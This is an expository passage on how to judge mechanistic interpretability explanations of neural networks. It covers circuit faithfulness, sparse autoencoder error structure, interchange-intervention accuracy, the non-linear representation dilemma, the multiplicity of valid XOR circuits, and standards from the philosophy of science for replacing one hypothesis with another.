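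The choice of baseline has changed conclusions before. In 2024 Gurnee found that sparse autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. Follow-up work compared the errors with changes that point from one real activation toward another, and the excess damage disappeared.

For circuits, the usual score is *faithfulness*. Marks and colleagues held every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived. Let m(C) be the average performance with only circuit C working, m(M) that of the full model and m(∅) that with nothing working. Then

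faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The formula averages performance before comparing, so opposite errors can cancel. For example, if the full model scores 2 on each of two prompts, the circuit scores 4 on one and 0 on the other, and m(∅) is 0, then faithfulness is a perfect 1.

Marks and colleagues' circuits for verb agreement are made of autoencoder latents. On average across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the comparison is uneven because some of the nodes are *error nodes*. Each contains everything the autoencoder missed at one place in the model and can carry as much information as a whole layer.

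The circuit that the researchers labelled and described in detail has a clear and plausible explanation, but its faithfulness is far lower, at 0.21 even when its error nodes are included. It handles subject-verb agreement when a clause separates the subject from its verb. After "The pilot that the guards admire", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". To keep the labelling manageable, they included only the 86 nodes with large effects. Some of the latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others carry this information past the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form.

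Other mechanisms don't necessarily produce the remaining 79%. Suppose a behaviour needs two parts that work in sequence. Keeping only one of them gives a faithfulness of 0, even though both are indispensable. Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing nodes from their feature circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task. A low score therefore shows that a circuit is insufficient by itself, but not that a separate share of the behaviour is left for a rival account to explain.

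Error nodes also explain why some accounts match a model exactly. Marks and colleagues write each activation vector as

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is whatever is left. This holds for any reconstruction, including a useless one, because e makes up the difference. The correction terms that Ameisen and colleagues added to their replacement model work the same way. Including e is good practice, since it keeps the unexplained part in view, but the exact match is then true by construction. The informative number is how much of the effect passes through the error nodes. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was smaller when the autoencoders seemed better, and suggested using it to measure their quality.

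### Patterns in what is left over

A rival account has something left to explain only if the current account's residual is not pure noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the residual is highly structured in autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from each activation vector to the autoencoder's error on that vector. The map predicted about half of the error's variance, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, usually with an R² between 0.7 and 0.95. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

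A linearly predictable error suggests that the autoencoder is missing whole subspaces of the activations. *Shrinkage* accounts for some of the predictable error, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error mostly pointed in directions that shrinkage doesn't explain.

The other part of the error, which no linear map could predict, is more relevant to the linear representation hypothesis. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part but left the unpredictable part about the same size. If that trend continues, no dictionary will be large enough to remove the unpredictable part. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

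Engels and colleagues doubt that the unpredictable part of the error consists of linear features that the dictionary has yet to learn. One of their tests uses squared length. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular feature directions of length 1, each switched on or off, its squared length equals the number of active features, which a linear probe can read. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the original activations almost perfectly, which fits the linear representation hypothesis, but it did much less well on the unpredictable error. They also trained new autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences support their doubt, but they are small.

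The unpredictable part of the error may have causes other than non-linear features. An autoencoder's encoder contains a threshold, so its output is a non-linear function of the activations, and the error would be partly non-linear even if every feature were a direction. When Engels and colleagues used a stronger encoder with the same dictionary, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5% but the unpredictable part barely changed, so the encoder is probably not the main cause. The dictionary's directions could still be wrong, as they were in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data. The residual is a reason to look for a better account, but it isn't evidence for any particular one.

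### Agreement under interventions

The strictest common score for an account of a network is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of cases in which the account correctly predicts the network's output after researchers copy activations from one run into another. Suppose the account says that a model adds three numbers by first adding the first two. Researchers run the model on 4 + 3 + 1 and copy the activations that supposedly hold the first sum into a run on 1 + 2 + 5. If the account is right, the answer should change from 8 to 7 + 5 = 12.

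Easy cases can inflate this score too. If the first two numbers have the same sum in both inputs for 60% of the pairs, the swap should not change the output for those pairs, so an account that picked irrelevant activations could score 60%.

A deeper problem is how researchers decide which activations hold the first sum. They usually use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to that sum. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, removing this limit allows any network to be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

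The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activation vectors and that every possible output has some activation vector that produces it. Because each vector then identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can assign to it the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, the map's inverse can return a vector that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The map is then in effect doing the computation, and the network only has to give different inputs different vectors.

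Sutter and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. In one of their tasks, a model has to complete a sentence with its indirect object, such as "Ann" after "Ann and Joe went out, and Joe gave a book to". Language models with random weights can't do this task, but with flexible maps they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on it.

If a rival account says that a variable is stored non-linearly and agrees with 100% of interventions, while the linear account agrees with 80%, the rival may fit better only because its map is more flexible. But allowing only linear maps assumes part of what the linear representation hypothesis claims, so success with a linear map doesn't show that only a linear description would work. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

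*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension. On this evidence, the restriction to linear representations has done little harm. However, researchers who search mostly with linear maps would rarely find a non-linear variable.

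Another reply is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others unlike them, which should expose a map that has only memorised the right values. This would be less effective against a map that has learned the algorithm itself. A third reply is to include the map's flexibility in the measurement. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A researcher could fix a class of maps in advance and credit an account only for the amount by which a trained network outscores a random one.

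### Many perfect explanations of one network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When each neuron in a circuit was read as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, a circuit had on average 535.8 complete readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The study also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 different ways altogether, with perfect agreement under interventions. Such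 explanations may disagree about the network's intermediate steps, because XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

The median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

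Nobody knows how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, and these rule out few explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more, but it also has far more neurons in which to find a match. Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

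If thousands of accounts fit a network perfectly, a new account that also fits perfectly is no reason to abandon the old one. The two must predict different results for some experiment before the evidence can favour either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as justifying causally why an explanation leaves out certain parts.

### A worked comparison of two accounts

Imperfect accounts at least make different mistakes. Suppose researchers test two invented accounts, A and B, on the same interventions. A correctly predicts 80% of the results. On a particular subset with 30% of the inputs, it predicts only 70%, so on the other inputs it must predict (80 − 0.3 × 70)/0.7, or about 84.3%. B is excellent on the subset and poor elsewhere:

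| Account | Subset (30% of inputs) | Other inputs (70%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 84.3% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |
| B on the subset, A elsewhere | 95% | 84.3% | 87.5% |

B should not replace A, since that would lower the overall score by 16.5 percentage points. But A should be amended, because A and B together describe the network better than A alone. If A's supporters claimed that it covers every input equally well, they now have to give up that claim.

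The case depends on how the researchers chose the subset. Suppose each intervention has two possible results, and an account C, which explains nothing, predicts them at random. C will be right on about half of the 20% that A gets wrong. A researcher who defines the subset after seeing the results, as the inputs on which C was right and A was wrong, can report a combined score of about 90%. That is higher than the 87.5% from combining A with B.

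The subset therefore needs a definition that doesn't refer to which account succeeded, such as "passages with more than ten groups of items" or "sums of two two-digit numbers". Researchers can find the subset by studying A's failures, as long as they then score the combination on new data. New data is even more important if they try many subsets, because some subset will favour B by luck.

Even if the subset is properly defined, the combined account may be just two formulas joined together. If the network really contains both mechanisms, some signal in it must determine which one prevails on a given input. The combined account is much stronger if it identifies that signal and correctly predicts that changing it will switch the network from the behaviour A predicts to the behaviour B predicts. Both mechanisms may also be active at once, as in entity binding, and then a weighted mixture would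 be a better amendment than a switch.

The overall scores also depend on the mix of inputs. If the scores within each group stay the same and the subset grows beyond about 58% of the inputs, B overtakes A. Two teams using different datasets could therefore each truthfully report that their own account is better. This is a good reason to fix the dataset in advance, as Lee and colleagues propose, and to report scores for each group of inputs as well as the average.

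After the amendment, 12.5% of the results remain unexplained. Only 1.5 percentage points come from the subset, and the other 11 come from inputs where B is no better than a coin toss. Further work on B would do little to explain the results on those inputs.

### What a replacement has to achieve

Researchers and philosophers disagree about when a new account should displace an old one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos set a demanding standard, under which a theory is falsified only when a rival explains its successes, makes new predictions and has some of them confirmed. A partial rival fails this test because it loses much of what the existing hypothesis explains. The "mine" and "yours" description of the Othello board does better, since it accounts for the earlier probing results and correctly predicted the effect of new edits.

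This standard keeps researchers from discarding a useful account for one that works only in a few favourable cases. But they may also keep an established account for a long time simply because it came first and has more successes.

Others see no need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to the view in philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. They also cite two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, A and B can both be kept if the scope of each is stated.

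An online assessment of superposition called *Case Study* applies scopes in this way. It rates the hypothesis as validated in toy models, but in real models as somewhere between merely proposed and supported by suggestive causal evidence. One reason for the lower rating is that redundant encoding or an oversized dictionary could also produce more recovered features than neurons. According to the assessment, later papers sometimes overstate the evidence by treating superposition as established in real models. Such scopes are useful if researchers set them before the next test, but shrinking the scope after every failure is another way to make a hypothesis irrefutable.

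On a pragmatic view, the better account is the one that helps people predict or control a model. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability research, which focuses on practical safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability research, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. Someone who needs predictions only for the subset should use B, whatever its overall score.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this view made a difference. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in part that explanations found by their method still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both points can be right, because an edit that works through a dormant pathway is a useful tool but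 weak evidence about how the unedited model behaves. So although usefulness is a good basis for choosing between methods, it is a poor one for choosing between hypotheses about mechanisms unless the mechanism explains why one method works better.

Some researchers think it is too early to talk about replacing hypotheses because the field has no theory firm enough to replace. They call interpretability *pre-paradigmatic*, a term associated with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because its researchers have not yet settled on a shared framework. Lee and colleagues come close to this view of the linear representation hypothesis. They warn that claims are "not even wrong" when papers use the hypothesis as a slogan to justify linear methods without specifying a feature or layer.

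This is fair to the weak form but less fair to superposition. The toy-model version makes quantitative predictions about when features share dimensions, and a rival account could make different predictions that turn out to be right.

### Refuting a claim without replacing it

Researchers can reject a universal claim before anyone has a better theory. The onion code is evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, even though nobody has a general theory of non-linear representation.

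An argument for a hypothesis can also fail when there is nothing to replace the hypothesis. In the dispute over the 50-neuron network, the argument failed even though Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the network.

Lakatos's standard seems to conflict with this, since it allows no falsification until there is a better theory. The conflict is smaller if we separate believing a claim from working with it. Researchers can accept that a claim is false as stated and keep using it as an approximation where it has worked, because they have nothing better. A sparse autoencoder can still be useful even though some features are not single directions, but researchers can't cite the refuted claim as the reason to trust the autoencoder's results.

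Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction for work that relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis turns out to be false for some model, layer and feature, theoretical results that depend on it no longer hold in that setting. Findings from experiments that used linear methods still hold, but the case for choosing those methods is weaker, especially if nobody tried a non-linear alternative that might have worked better.
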